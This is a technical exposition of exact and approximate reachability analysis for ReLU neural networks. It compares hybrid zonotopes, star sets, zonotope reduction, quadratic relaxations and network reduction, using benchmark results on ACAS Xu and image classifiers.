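If $\beta = 1$, the first constraint requires $\xi_1 + \xi_3 = 2$. Neither variable can exceed 1, so both equal 1, and therefore $v = x$. The second constraint lets $\xi_2$ take any value from −1 to 1, which gives the sloping segment. If $\beta = -1$, the second constraint requires $\xi_2 = 1$, so $x = 0$, and $v$ ranges from $-a$ to 0 as $\xi_1$ varies.

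One ReLU therefore takes four continuous variables, one two-valued variable and two constraints. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, get the same counts with a different construction. They intersect a parallelogram with the union of two shifted copies, which touch the original exactly along the two segments.

### Joining the neurons into a network

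To build the set for a whole network, a program proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the input set, for example a box with one generator per input.
2. It adds a separate copy of the ReLU set for every neuron. At this stage nothing connects the neurons.
3. For each neuron, it adds the equation that sets the pre-activation equal to the bias plus the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. This intersects the set with a hyperplane.
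4. It applies the last layer's affine map.

None of these steps splits a set or solves an LP. Step 3 adds a third constraint per neuron. For $n_N$ neurons and an input zonotope with $n_x$ generators, the result has

- $n_x + 4n_N$ continuous variables,
- $n_N$ two-valued variables,
- $3n_N$ constraints.

For an ACAS Xu network, with 300 neurons and five inputs, the formula gives 1205 continuous variables, 300 two-valued variables and 900 constraints.

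The table compares the formula's size with the number of pieces for several networks. Ortiz and colleagues trained the second and fourth, one to imitate a controller and the other to approximate $\cos x_1 + \sin x_2$.

| Network | Neurons | Continuous variables | Two-valued variables | Constraints | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example from earlier | 3 | 14 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Controller | 12 | 50 | 12 | 36 | 32 |
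| Tent map, 20 layers | 40 | 161 | 40 | 120 | 1,048,576 |
| $\cos x_1 + \sin x_2$ | 40 | 162 | 40 | 120 | 829 |
| ACAS Xu, Property 9 | 300 | 1205 | 300 | 900 | 338,600 |

The two 40-neuron networks have formulas of almost the same size, but one has over a thousand times as many pieces. The count of 829 pieces is close to the average-case heuristic $N^d/d!$, which gives 800 for 40 neurons and two inputs. The other $2^{40} - 829$ choices of $\beta$ (about $10^{12}$) lead to contradictory equations.

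The number of two-valued variables depends on the order of construction. Zhang and Xu's earlier method, in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022), cuts the set at each unstable neuron, sets the neuron's output to zero in one half, and takes the union of the two halves. Each half carries a copy of all the earlier variables, so $q$ two-valued variables become $2q + 1$. Starting from none, 20 unstable neurons produce 1,048,575 two-valued variables. Ortiz and colleagues' method never copies the set, so it needs only 20 such variables.

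### Why a short formula can describe so many pieces

The formula for an ACAS Xu network is little more than the network's weights rearranged. Its constraints contain about 15,000 non-zero coefficients, and the network has 13,000 weights. Even with all the zeros written out, the constraint matrix takes about 11 MB, while a list of the 338,600 star sets of Property 9 takes up to 5 GB. The weights already describe all the pieces compactly, and the hybrid zonotope puts them in a form that set operations can use.

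Answering questions about a hybrid zonotope can still take exponential time. To find out whether it is empty, for example, we must check whether any choice of $\beta$ makes the equations solvable. This is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an LP in which some variables can take only whole-number values or, as here, only two values. Deciding whether an MILP has a solution is NP-complete, and in the worst case the time grows like $2^q$.

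The unsafe set in Property 3 of ACAS Xu is defined by four half-spaces of the form $h \cdot y \le g$. A slack variable for the gap between the two sides turns each inequality into an equation, which adds one continuous variable and one constraint per inequality. Checking the property then means solving a single MILP with 1209 continuous variables, 300 two-valued variables and 904 constraints. Enumeration would instead solve many small LPs, each with five unknowns.

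A solver can avoid trying every choice of $\beta$ by first letting the two-valued variables range over the whole interval from −1 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary LP over a larger convex set. If that LP has no solution, the hybrid zonotope is empty. Otherwise the solver fixes some of the variables and tries again, and a single LP may rule out many pieces. For a safety question, it is enough to check whether the set crosses a given limit. Bird and colleagues note that this is usually faster than finding the exact maximum of an output, which is also an MILP.

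Chung and Kousik measured how long such checks take on networks with two inputs and two outputs, using Gurobi on a 24-core desktop:

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Time for one check, s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0.008 |
| 60 | 60 | 0.026 |
| 120 | 120 | 0.101 |
| 240 | 240 | 0.317 |
| 120, 120 | 240 | 0.423 |
| 80, 80, 80 | 240 | 1.396 |

Doubling the neurons from 120 to 240 only tripled the time, far below the worst-case growth. With 240 neurons in total, three layers took more than four times as long as one. But the networks have only two inputs, which limits how many pieces they can have (at most 28,921 for the single layer of 240), so these times may not generalize to networks with more inputs.

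The checks were part of a method that trains a network until its exact reachable set avoids an unsafe region. An earlier method by the same researchers, whose representation grows exponentially, took 320 seconds per training step with 20 neurons, while the new one took 0.011 seconds. This comparison overstates the advantage of hybrid zonotopes. A single layer of 20 neurons on two inputs has at most 211 regions, so a tree search that skipped the impossible patterns would also have been fast.

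Listing the pieces individually removes the advantage of storing them in one formula. *zonoLAB* (Koeln, Bird and colleagues, 2023) describes a MATLAB toolbox that plots each polytope in a hybrid zonotope separately, after first finding every choice of $\beta$ that gives a non-empty polytope. Plotting one random three-dimensional polytope with 50 generators and 26 constraints required solving 15,432 linear programs and took about a minute.

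### What the set form adds to a mixed-integer encoding

Verifiers encoded ReLU networks as MILPs before hybrid zonotopes existed. If a neuron's pre-activation lies between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$, the usual encoding of $x = \max(0, v)$ is

$$x \ge 0, \quad x \ge v, \quad x \le u\delta, \quad x \le v - \ell(1-\delta), \quad \delta \in \{0,1\}.$$

Setting $\delta = 1$ forces $x = v$, and setting $\delta = 0$ forces $x = 0$. This also takes one two-valued variable per neuron. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), whose verification tool PyRAT includes hybrid zonotopes, describe them in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* as a way to produce an MILP encoding that leaves the difficulty to the solver. They find that the approach currently works only on small networks.

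The set form is more convenient when the reachable set is one step in a longer calculation. Affine maps, intersections, unions and products of hybrid zonotopes have explicit matrix formulas, so a program can pass one network's output set to another network or to a vehicle model. The input and unsafe sets can also be non-convex. In one of Chung and Kousik's tests, the unsafe set was everything outside a non-convex safe set, and describing it took 84 continuous variables, 22 binary variables and 60 constraints.

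Ortiz and colleagues also stress that the set of all pairs $(x, f(x))$ for inputs in a large box can be reused once it is built. To analyse a smaller input set, they intersect the pairs with it and keep the output coordinates. For ACAS Xu, a new input box adds five continuous variables and five constraints. Intersecting the pairs with the unsafe outputs and instead keeping the input coordinates gives every unsafe input in one formula.

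They used this on a network that tells handwritten ones from sevens. It has 784 inputs but only ten hidden neurons, so the formula has 824 continuous variables, ten two-valued variables and 30 constraints. They started from the average image of each digit and let every pixel vary by a growing fraction of its standard deviation. The network classified 99.5% of test images correctly, but at a fraction of about 0.3 it misclassified some images in the set. The large number of inputs caused little difficulty because inputs add no two-valued variables.

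Storing all the pieces in one formula does not make the underlying problem easier. Someone could write the same equations by hand as an ordinary MILP encoding, and solving it would involve the same choices.

### Making the formula smaller

The most effective reduction is to leave out the stable neurons. The program can substitute a stable neuron's affine formula directly, adding no variables or constraints, so only unstable neurons count in the size formula. If 60 of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network are unstable, the set has 245 continuous variables, 60 two-valued variables and 180 constraints.

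The formula requires bounds on every neuron's range. Computing the tightest bounds means solving two MILPs per neuron, which soon becomes impractical. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) instead uses CROWN, a fast method that runs on a GPU and bounds neurons with linear functions. Loose bounds keep the set exact but add unnecessary binary variables for some stable neurons.

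A formula reused for many input sets, however, must cover a large domain, over which more neurons are unstable and their ranges are wider. Wider ranges slow the solver because its LPs describe much larger sets than the true one and rule out fewer choices. For a single safety question, it is usually better to build the formula for that question's input set alone.

Other reductions remove redundancy after the set is built. If two generators are parallel, including their entries in the constraints, the program can merge them. It can also solve a constraint for one variable. If the limits on the other variables already keep that variable between −1 and 1, the program can substitute the solution everywhere and drop both the variable and the constraint. In an example from *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (2020), the intersection of two zonotopes starts with four generators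 and two constraints. Two such substitutions reduce it to two generators and no constraints.

Two-valued variables are harder to remove. Bird and colleagues list all the non-empty choices of $\beta$. If a variable has the same value in all of them, they replace it with a constant, and if it is a linear combination of other variables, they replace it with that combination. This is exact, but it requires the long list that the formula was supposed to avoid. To make the list easier to find, they update it as the set grows, starting from the choices already known to be non-empty when an operation adds new two-valued variables.

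If the exact formula is still too hard to solve, the program can approximate some neurons. Letting a neuron's $\beta$ vary continuously between −1 and 1 replaces its two segments with the triangle they span. Zhang and Xu rank all unstable neurons, across all layers and time steps, by the area of this triangle, $-\ell u/2$. A neuron with range −1 to 3 scores 1.5, while one with range −0.1 to 5 scores 0.25. The user chooses a limit $N_b$, and the program keeps the $N_b$ highest-scoring neurons exact and relaxes the rest.

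Raising $N_b$ never makes the computed set larger, and the set is exact once $N_b$ reaches the number of unstable neurons. The score is a heuristic, because a neuron with a large triangle may have little influence on the output. Relaxing a neuron turns its two-valued variable into a continuous one but keeps all three constraints, so it reduces solving time but not the length of the formula.

### Repeated control steps

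Suppose a ReLU network $f$ controls a system whose state evolves as $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bf(x_k)$. Each action changes the network's next input, so an exact method that lists pieces has to pass every piece from one step through the network at the next, where each may split again.

With hybrid zonotopes, each step adds one more copy of the network's variables and constraints. Ortiz and colleagues show that, for $n$ state variables, $k$ steps add

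$$4kn_N \text{ continuous variables}, \qquad kn_N \text{ two-valued variables}, \qquad k(n + 3n_N) \text{ constraints}.$$

The formula has to keep the variables from earlier steps because they tie each control action to the state that caused it. If we computed the possible states and the possible actions separately and added the two sets, we would include combinations in which the controller responds to a state the system is not in.

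Ortiz and colleagues tested this on a simple system with a position and a velocity, using their 12-neuron controller. Five steps require 60 binary variables, which allow about $10^{18}$ combinations, but only eight combinations gave non-empty sets. Each of the eight corresponds to a different sequence of control rules, and together they divide the initial square of states by the sequence each state will follow. All the states ended up in the goal region.

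Zhang and Xu's 2026 paper extends the method to recurrent networks, with one network modeling the physical system and another controlling it. Each hidden neuron receives the previous layer's current values and its own layer's values from the previous time step. The sets of these values both come from the same initial state, so the program stacks them and keeps only one copy of their common variables and constraints. This gives the set of all pairs of an initial state and the state at step $t$, without first converting the recurrent networks into one large ordinary network.

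Their main test has two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables. The two networks have four and eight hidden neurons. The table gives the number of unstable neurons accumulated by each step and the resulting size of the set of pairs, starting from a box of initial states:

| Step | Unstable neurons | Continuous variables | Two-valued variables | Constraints | Pieces at most |
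|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 24 | 5 | 15 | 32 |
| 4 | 6 | 28 | 6 | 18 | 64 |
| 5 | 9 | 40 | 9 | 27 | 512 |

The initial state counts as step 1, so the networks have run four times by step 5. Without the stability test, their hidden neurons alone would have required 48 binary variables. The savings depend on the states staying in a fairly small region. If the reachable set spreads out over time, more neurons become unstable at each step.

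Checking safety up to step $T$ takes $T - 1$ MILPs, one for each later step. When a check fails, the same pairs give the initial states that lead to the unsafe region, and Zhang and Xu use them to trace unsafe sequences through all five steps. They also compute relaxed sets that keep only two neurons exact. In the plots, the exact sets lie inside the relaxed ones. In a second example with ten hidden neurons, the relaxed set shrinks as $N_b$ rises.

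Zhang and Xu give no running times or numerical measure of the error, so we cannot tell from their paper how much time the relaxation saves or how much accuracy it loses. Chung and Kousik report times for a related problem, in which a 20-neuron network chooses a manoeuvre for a drifting car and a 24-neuron network predicts the car's path. Checking the combined set against the obstacles and the goal took 0.039 seconds on average.

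## Replacing many exact pieces with fewer approximate ones

At an unstable neuron, a program can enclose both halves of the set in one convex set instead of splitting them. The number of sets then stays small, often at one for the whole network. But the result is an over-approximation, so the program can raise false alarms.

### The triangle and the parallelogram

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation $x$ ranges from $\ell < 0$ to $u > 0$, and let $y = \max(0, x)$. The possible pairs $(x, y)$ form two segments, one from $(\ell, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and one from there to $(u, u)$. The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with these three corners:

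$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u(x - \ell)}{u - \ell}.$$

The last inequality comes from the line through $(\ell, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The triangle's area is $-\ell u/2$.

A zonotope has to be symmetric about its centre, so it encloses the two segments in a parallelogram with vertical sides at $x = \ell$ and $x = u$. If the other two sides have slope $s$ between 0 and 1, the parallelogram must be tall enough to cover every value of $y - sx$. The smallest of these values is 0, at $x = 0$, and the largest is either $-s\ell$, at the left end, or $(1-s)u$, at the right end. The height is therefore smallest when these two are equal, which gives

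$$s = \frac{u}{u-\ell}, \qquad sx \le y \le s(x - \ell).$$

The height is $-\ell u/(u-\ell)$ and the width is $u - \ell$, so the area is $-\ell u$, exactly twice that of the triangle.

For $\ell = -1$ and $u = 3$, the slope is 3/4. The triangle has area 1.5 and the parallelogram has area 3. At $x = 1$ the neuron's true output is 1, while the triangle allows 1 to 1.5 and the parallelogram allows 0.75 to 1.5. The parallelogram also allows outputs as low as −0.75, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

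Tran and colleagues also compare a third shape, used by the verifier DeepPoly, which keeps the upper line but only one of the two lower bounds. In this example, the resulting triangle has area 6 if the bound kept is $y \ge 0$ and area 2 if it is $y \ge x$.

### One star set for the whole network

Star sets can use the smallest triangle because their predicates accept any linear inequality. At each unstable neuron, the approximate star method of Tran and colleagues does the following:

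1. It finds $\ell$ and $u$ with LPs.
2. It adds a new variable to $\alpha$, which stands for the neuron's output.
3. It adds the triangle's three inequalities to the predicate, with $x$ written in terms of the old variables.
4. It replaces the neuron's coordinate with the new variable.

Stable neurons need no approximation. If the input set has $m$ variables and $p$ inequalities, a network with $N$ neurons produces one set with at most $m + N$ variables and $p + 3N$ inequalities. For ACAS Xu, these limits are 305 variables and 910 inequalities. An exact piece has at most 310 inequalities in five variables, so each LP over the approximate set can be much larger. But the whole approximate analysis needs at most 600 LPs to find the neurons' ranges, while the exact method may need that many for a single path.

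The earlier example with seven pieces shows how the error enters. Its inputs form the square $[-1,1]^2$, the first layer computes $h_1 = \max(0, x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1-x_2)$, and the output is $\max(0, h_1+h_2-1)$. Both first-layer neurons have range −2 to 2, so their upper lines are

$$h_1 \le \frac{x_1+x_2}{2} + 1, \qquad h_2 \le \frac{x_1-x_2}{2} + 1.$$

Adding these gives $h_1 + h_2 - 1 \le x_1 + 1 \le 2$, although the true maximum is 1. The final star set has five variables and 13 inequalities, and it puts the output between 0 and 2. These are the results of the different methods:

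| Method | Sets at the end | Input to the last neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 7 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Approximate star | 1 | −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Zonotope | 1 | −2 to 2 | −1 to 2 |
| Intervals | 1 | −1 to 3 | 0 to 3 |

If outputs of 2.5 or more are unsafe, the star set and the zonotope both prove the network safe. If the limit is 1.5 instead, only the exact method avoids a false alarm.

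The error grows from layer to layer because errors add up and because wider ranges produce larger triangles. At the input $(1, 0)$, the triangles allow $h_1$ and $h_2$ to be 1.5 instead of 1, and the next layer adds the two errors. The last neuron's triangle has area 1 for the computed range of −1 to 2, compared with 0.5 for the true range of −1 to 1. In a larger network, wider ranges also cause the analysis to treat some stable neurons as unstable and give them unnecessary triangles.

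The approximate set also loses the exact link between inputs and outputs, so NNV cannot use it to compute the exact set of unsafe inputs. When the set overlaps the unsafe region, NNV runs sample inputs through the network to look for a real violation. If it finds none, it returns "unknown".

### Relaxed stars

The approximate star method still solves up to two LPs per neuron, which takes too long on large image networks. A relaxed star replaces some of these LPs with quick estimates. According to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, a relaxation parameter determines how many LPs the program solves. At zero, the method is the same as the approximate star. Higher values save time but produce larger sets, which always contain the approximate star set.

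Estimating a neuron's range from separate limits on its inputs takes less work, but it hardly changes the number of sets, variables and inequalities. In the example, the limits $0 \le h_1 \le 2$ and $0 \le h_2 \le 2$ give the last neuron an estimated range of −1 to 3 instead of −1 to 2. The wider range raises the neuron's upper line, which increases the largest possible output from 2 to 2.25.

VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation*, a page of NNV's documentation, warns that even relaxed stars may be intractable for very large networks that label every pixel of a street scene. For these networks, it recommends a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

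### Merging pieces after a split

A program can also split sets exactly and then merge some of the resulting pieces. *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (2023) describes an algorithm that merges polytopes in groups of a size $d$ chosen by the user. If every layer multiplies the number of sets by ten and $d = 10$, the number stays constant. With $d = 1$, the algorithm merges nothing and is exact.

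The tightest convex set that a program can merge pieces into is their convex hull. With vertex lists, it pools the vertices and deletes those that are no longer corners. Star sets need no vertices, because, as *Guaranteed Reach-Avoid for Black-Box Systems through Narrow Gaps via Neural Network Reachability* (2024) notes, sets of this form have a closed-form hull. To derive it for two star sets, take a weighted average of a point from each, with weights $t$ and $1-t$, and write $\beta_1 = t\alpha_1$ and $\beta_2 = (1-t)\alpha_2$. The hull is the set of all points

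$$t c_1 + (1-t) c_2 + G_1\beta_1 + G_2\beta_2$$

$$\text{with} \quad C_1\beta_1 \le t\,d_1, \quad C_2\beta_2 \le (1-t)\,d_2, \quad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

All of this is linear in $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $t$, so the hull is another star set and can be computed without solving an LP. But its description is slightly longer than the two original descriptions combined. Merging two ACAS Xu pieces with five variables and 28 inequalities each gives one set with 11 variables and 58 inequalities. Merging this way reduces the number of sets that enter the next layer but saves no memory at that point.

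The error from merging depends on the gaps between the pieces. In the example, the first layer produces a triangle, two of its edges and one of its corners. Their hull is the triangle, so merging adds no error. The last neuron then cuts one set instead of three, and the program ends with two pieces instead of seven, while the output range is still correct. Merging only the two edges would add error, because their hull is the whole triangle.

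A box is a simpler enclosure. Computing it takes two LPs per coordinate for each piece, and storing it takes two numbers per coordinate, but it discards every relation between coordinates. In the example, the box around the first layer's outputs is the square [0, 2] × [0, 2], and the largest output becomes 3.

Merging can also make later layers split more. An exact piece of an ACAS Xu network has at most five dimensions, even in a layer of 50 neurons. The hull of two such pieces can have 11 dimensions and a box can have 50, so the next layer's boundaries can cut them in more directions.

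Merging the final pieces is safer than merging inside the network. If the unsafe set is a single half-space, replacing the final pieces with their convex hull never causes a false alarm, because a linear function reaches its maximum over the hull at a point in one of the pieces. The unsafe set of ACAS Xu Property 3 is an intersection of four half-spaces, so the hull could overlap it even if no piece does.

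Hybrid zonotopes can also be used to find the hull. Letting all their two-valued variables vary continuously gives a convex set, usually larger than the hull. In the example, with the same neuron ranges, this set has an output range of 0 to 2, the same as the approximate star's, while the hull's is 0 to 1. A formula is called sharp if the two sets are equal. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (Glunt, Robbins and colleagues, 2025) shows how to rewrite a formula to make it sharp and uses this to find the hull of a level set of a ReLU network. Finding a sharp formula must be hard in general, since a single LP over it could then answer an NP-complete question.

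### Reducing zonotopes

A zonotope gains one generator for every unstable neuron, because the height of the parallelogram enclosing the neuron's ReLU graph adds a new direction in which the set can vary. Zonotope reduction encloses the set in another zonotope with fewer generators. The result is still a single set, and later layers take less time and memory to process.

There are two common ways to remove surplus generators. Boxing encloses them in a box, whose half-width in each coordinate is the sum of their absolute values. Absorption writes each surplus generator as a combination of some that it keeps, then lengthens those to cover it. Take a zonotope with generators $(2,-2)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, which has area 28, and reduce it to two generators:

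- Boxing all three gives $(4,0)$ and $(0,3)$, a rectangle of area 48.
- Absorbing $(1,0)$, which equals $\tfrac14(2,-2) + \tfrac12(1,1)$, gives $(2.5,-2.5)$ and $(1.5,1.5)$, with area 30.

Absorption works less well when the generators it keeps are nearly parallel, because the combinations then need large coefficients.

The next affine map can magnify the error. The generator $(1,-1)$ moves two coordinates in opposite directions, so their sum stays constant. Enclosing it in a box lets the coordinates move independently, so a neuron that adds them appears to range from −2 to 2. This is called the wrapping effect, and repeated boxing makes it worse.

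Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, choose between boxing and absorption separately for each surplus generator $g$. Let $M$ be the next linear map, $G^*$ the matrix of generators available for absorption, and $v$ the coefficients for which $g = G^*v$. Their method absorbs $g$ if

$$\big\|\,|M|\,|g|\,\big\|_1 > \big\|\,|MG^*|\,|v|\,\big\|_1,$$

where the bars take absolute values entry by entry and the norm adds up the entries. The two sides estimate how much $g$ will widen the set's bounding box after the next map if the program boxes it or absorbs it.

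In tests on eleven scenarios with nonlinear dynamical systems, RAZeR gave tighter sets than the best fixed method in almost all cases and took 10% longer on average. It did worse in some scenarios where it predicted the next map poorly. Krsmanović and colleagues suggest using it for neural network verification but did not test this. Prediction should be easier in a network, because the next layer's weights are known in advance. The benefit for ACAS Xu would be small, since a zonotope for one of its networks has at most 305 generators. Zonotopes for image networks, however, can have many thousands.

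### When one set is enough

In 2020, Bak and colleagues tried NNV's approximate star method, which uses a single set, on the 180 ACAS Xu instances they had used to test nnenum. It solved 68 of them, all of which exact enumeration also solved quickly. The largest difference in runtime was on Property 3 with network 3-3, which took 1.2 seconds with a single set and 3.1 seconds with exact enumeration. They concluded that a single set offers little benefit on these benchmarks.

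No over-approximation can settle the 45 unsafe instances, so the method settled about half of the 135 safe ones. The ones it settled were probably all from Properties 3 and 4, which have small input sets. Nnenum took at least 10 seconds on every safe instance of Properties 1 and 2, which does not fit such small time differences.

Approximate stars look much better in an earlier table by Tran and colleagues, where they proved 14 of 17 instances safe. The table below shows those results alongside the results for all 45 networks in *NNV*. Each entry is the number of instances that the method proved safe.

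| Method | 2019 selection (17 safe) | Property 3, 2020 (42 safe) | Property 4, 2020 (42 safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepPoly's method | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Approximate star | 14 | 29 | 32 |

(The text of *NNV* gives 19 instead of 10 for DeepPoly's method on Property 3.)

The choice of instances explains most of the difference between 14 of 17 and 68 of 180. All 17 instances in the 2019 table were safe, and 11 were from Property 3. The input sets may also have been smaller. The 2019 table lists five networks as safe for Property 2 that Bak and colleagues found unsafe, so the two papers cannot have tested the same problem. Zonotopes proved Property 3 on four networks in 2019 but on only two of all 45 networks in 2020. *NNV* mentions additional tests on subsets of the input sets, and the results in the 2019 table may come from similar subsets.

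The approximate star method was about 25 times faster than NNV's exact method in the 2020 tests, taking 52 seconds for Property 3 and 19 seconds for Property 4 across all 45 networks. Nnenum's faster exact search removed most of that advantage.

Approximation is more useful on image networks, where exact methods often fail to finish. In their robustness tests on a handwritten digit, Tran and colleagues also ran the approximate methods. The table gives the largest change to every pixel that each method could prove harmless:

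| Hidden layers | Neurons | Zonotope | DeepPoly's method | Approximate star | Exact star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0048 | at least 0.0058 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.0087 | 0.0095 | 0.0101 | timed out |
| 2 | 1000 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 | timed out |
| 1 | 2000 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | timed out |
| 1 | 4000 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | timed out |

The three approximate methods gave the same result on networks with one hidden layer and differed only on deeper ones, where errors can accumulate. On the one network where we know the exact method's limit, the approximate star proved at most 83% of it.

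Some applications can tolerate false alarms. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* searches for a set of pixels that can change without turning one answer into another. An inconclusive check only makes the search return fewer pixels, so its guarantee remains valid. With approximate stars and a statistical variant, the search averaged 12 seconds per image for a digit classifier and 47 seconds for a traffic-sign classifier.

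### Quadratic constraints

Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, obtain tighter single sets by using quadratic inequalities. They describe a ReLU by

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y(x-y) \ge 0.$$

The first two inequalities make $y(x-y)$ zero or negative, so the third forces it to be zero. Therefore $y$ is either 0 or $x$, and the description is exact.

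The error comes from how the program combines the constraints to bound an output. To prove that an output is at most $b$, it writes each constraint as an expression that is at least zero, then searches for non-negative weights such that $b$ minus the output equals the weighted sum of these expressions plus a quadratic expression that is never negative. This search is a semidefinite program, a generalisation of an LP that takes much longer to solve. If it succeeds, the output cannot exceed $b$, but the smallest $b$ it can prove may be larger than the true maximum.

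Khalife and colleagues reduce this error with additional constraints that each relate up to ten neurons. They also compute a polytope around each hidden layer's outputs to get tighter ranges for the next layer. The table gives the average width of the computed range for the "clear of conflict" score on the large input set of ACAS Xu Property 1. For the quadratic methods, the times are the reported solver times per bound multiplied by ten, because each network has five outputs with two bounds each.

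| Method | Average width | Time per network |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes (the CORA toolbox) | 5241.5 | 0.16 s |
| α-CROWN, which optimises CROWN's linear bounds | 373.3 | 3.1 s |
| Approximate star (NNV) | 332.0 | 5.9 s |
| Quadratic, each neuron separate | 182.2 | 83 s |
| Quadratic, neurons linked | 128.2 | 40 min |
| Quadratic, linked and with tighter ranges | 93.1 | 43 min, plus the time to compute the polytopes |

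For a single neuron, the zonotope's parallelogram has only twice the area of the star's triangle, but after six layers the zonotope's output range is 16 times as wide as the star's. Error builds up similarly in the hidden layers. In the fifth layer, the polytopes made the neurons' ranges 39% narrower on average than interval arithmetic did, and in the sixth layer they made them 62% narrower.

When Khalife and colleagues gave these tighter neuron ranges to α-CROWN, its output ranges became about a third narrower. Loose neuron ranges can therefore cause much of the error in a single-set method, and a program can tighten them without changing the shape it uses to enclose each ReLU.

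## Changing the network so that fewer neurons split

Developers can also make verification easier by changing the network instead of the analysis. Removing neurons that never switch between active and inactive leaves every output the same. Removing other neurons changes the outputs, but a program can add an error term that covers the difference, so a safety proof for the smaller network with this term also holds for the original. If developers retrain a network to make its neurons more stable, a proof about the retrained network doesn't carry over to the original.

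Retraining is the only change to the network meant to directly reduce the number of pieces. Removing a stable neuron reduces the work per piece but not the number of pieces, because a stable neuron never splits the set.

### Removing stable neurons exactly

A program can delete an always-off neuron and fold the weights of an always-on neuron into the next layer. Let $W_1^{\text{on}}$ be the rows of $W_1$ that belong to always-on neurons and $W_2^{\text{on}}$ the matching columns of $W_2$, and mark the unstable neurons with $\pm$. The next layer's pre-activation is then

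$$x_2 = W_2^{\text{on}} W_1^{\text{on}}\, y_0 \;+\; W_2^{\pm}\max(0,\, W_1^{\pm} y_0 + b_1^{\pm}) \;+\; b_2 + W_2^{\text{on}} b_1^{\text{on}} .$$

The first term skips the ReLU layer, and many verifiers cannot handle such a skip. In *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) therefore send the term through new neurons, one for each neuron in the next layer. They raise the biases of the new neurons until all of them are always on, then subtract the same amounts from their outputs.

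For example, take inputs from the square $[-1,1]^2$ and four neurons:

$$a = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 3), \quad b = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 + 2),$$

$$c = \max(0, x_1 - x_2 + 3), \quad d = \max(0, x_1 - x_2),$$

with output $a - b + c - d$. Neuron $a$ is always off, $b$ and $c$ are always on, and $d$ is unstable. The always-on neurons contribute $-b + c = 1 - 2x_2$, which ranges from −1 to 3. Adding 1 makes it non-negative, so a single neuron $m = \max(0, 2 - 2x_2)$ can replace both, and the output becomes $m - d - 1$. Two neurons now do the work of four. The network still splits the square into two pieces, because only $d$ ever cut it.

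Merging reduces the number of neurons only if a layer has more always-on neurons than the next layer has neurons in total. Zhong and colleagues therefore start at the last hidden layer, which feeds only a few outputs, and work backwards.

### Compressing for every valid input

The number of neurons a program can remove depends on the input set. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses the whole input domain, for example all images whose 784 pixels lie between 0 and 1. The compressed network then gives the same output as the original on every valid image and can replace it permanently.

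Proving that a neuron is stable over such a large domain is hard, but proving that it is unstable takes only one input that switches it on and another that switches it off. The method first runs the training data through the network and rules out every neuron that occurs in both states. It then uses an MILP to search for an input that puts as many of the remaining neurons as possible into a state not yet observed. When no input puts any of them into a new state, all the remaining neurons are stable. The whole search takes a single solver run. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the median speedup over an earlier method was 183-fold.

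How much of a network can be removed depends on how it was trained. With ordinary training, almost no neurons could be removed. Serra, Yu and colleagues also trained networks with $\ell_1$ regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights that pushes many weights towards zero. On MNIST, with an amount of regularisation that did not reduce accuracy, they could remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections. On CIFAR-10, they removed up to 56% of the connections.

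The largest networks tested had two layers of 800 neurons or five layers of 100, and solving the MILP takes too long for very large networks. A faster method skips the MILP and treats a neuron as stable if it never switches between active and inactive on the training data. Only about 1% of the neurons selected this way changed state on the test data. That may be good enough for compression, but not for a safety proof, because an untested input could still change the state of a deleted neuron.

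### Compressing for one question

Over a small input set, many more neurons are stable. Zhong and colleagues build a new reduced network for each verification question, using CROWN's bounds to find stable neurons. They tested robustness to small changes in images on 12 networks, and the reduced networks had on average 10.6 times fewer neurons. The table shows five of the networks, with average running times for α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier built on CROWN:

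| Network | Neurons before | Neurons after | Time before, s | Time after, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,536 | 992 | 100.5 | 89.8 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 3,251 | 43.3 | 26.2 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 62,464 | 6,495 | 26.9 | 20.0 |
| CIFAR-10, residual (ResNet-4b) | 14,436 | 7,607 | 39.3 | 30.8 |
| CIFAR-100, large residual | 286,820 | 7,207 | 14.3 | 5.7 |

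(Residual networks have connections that skip layers. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes.)

The largest network shrank 40-fold, but the verifier became only 2.5 times faster. The verifier never needed to branch on the stable neurons, so removing them makes each step faster but doesn't reduce the branching. The reduction also turns convolutions into fully connected layers, which can take longer to compute. Across all 12 networks, α,β-CROWN settled 346 of 359 questions within five minutes, up from 335 before the reduction.

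PRIMA, a verifier whose running time depends more heavily on layer width, gained more. On the five networks with over 40,000 neurons, the number of properties it proved rose from 11 to 42, although it had previously crashed on one of them.

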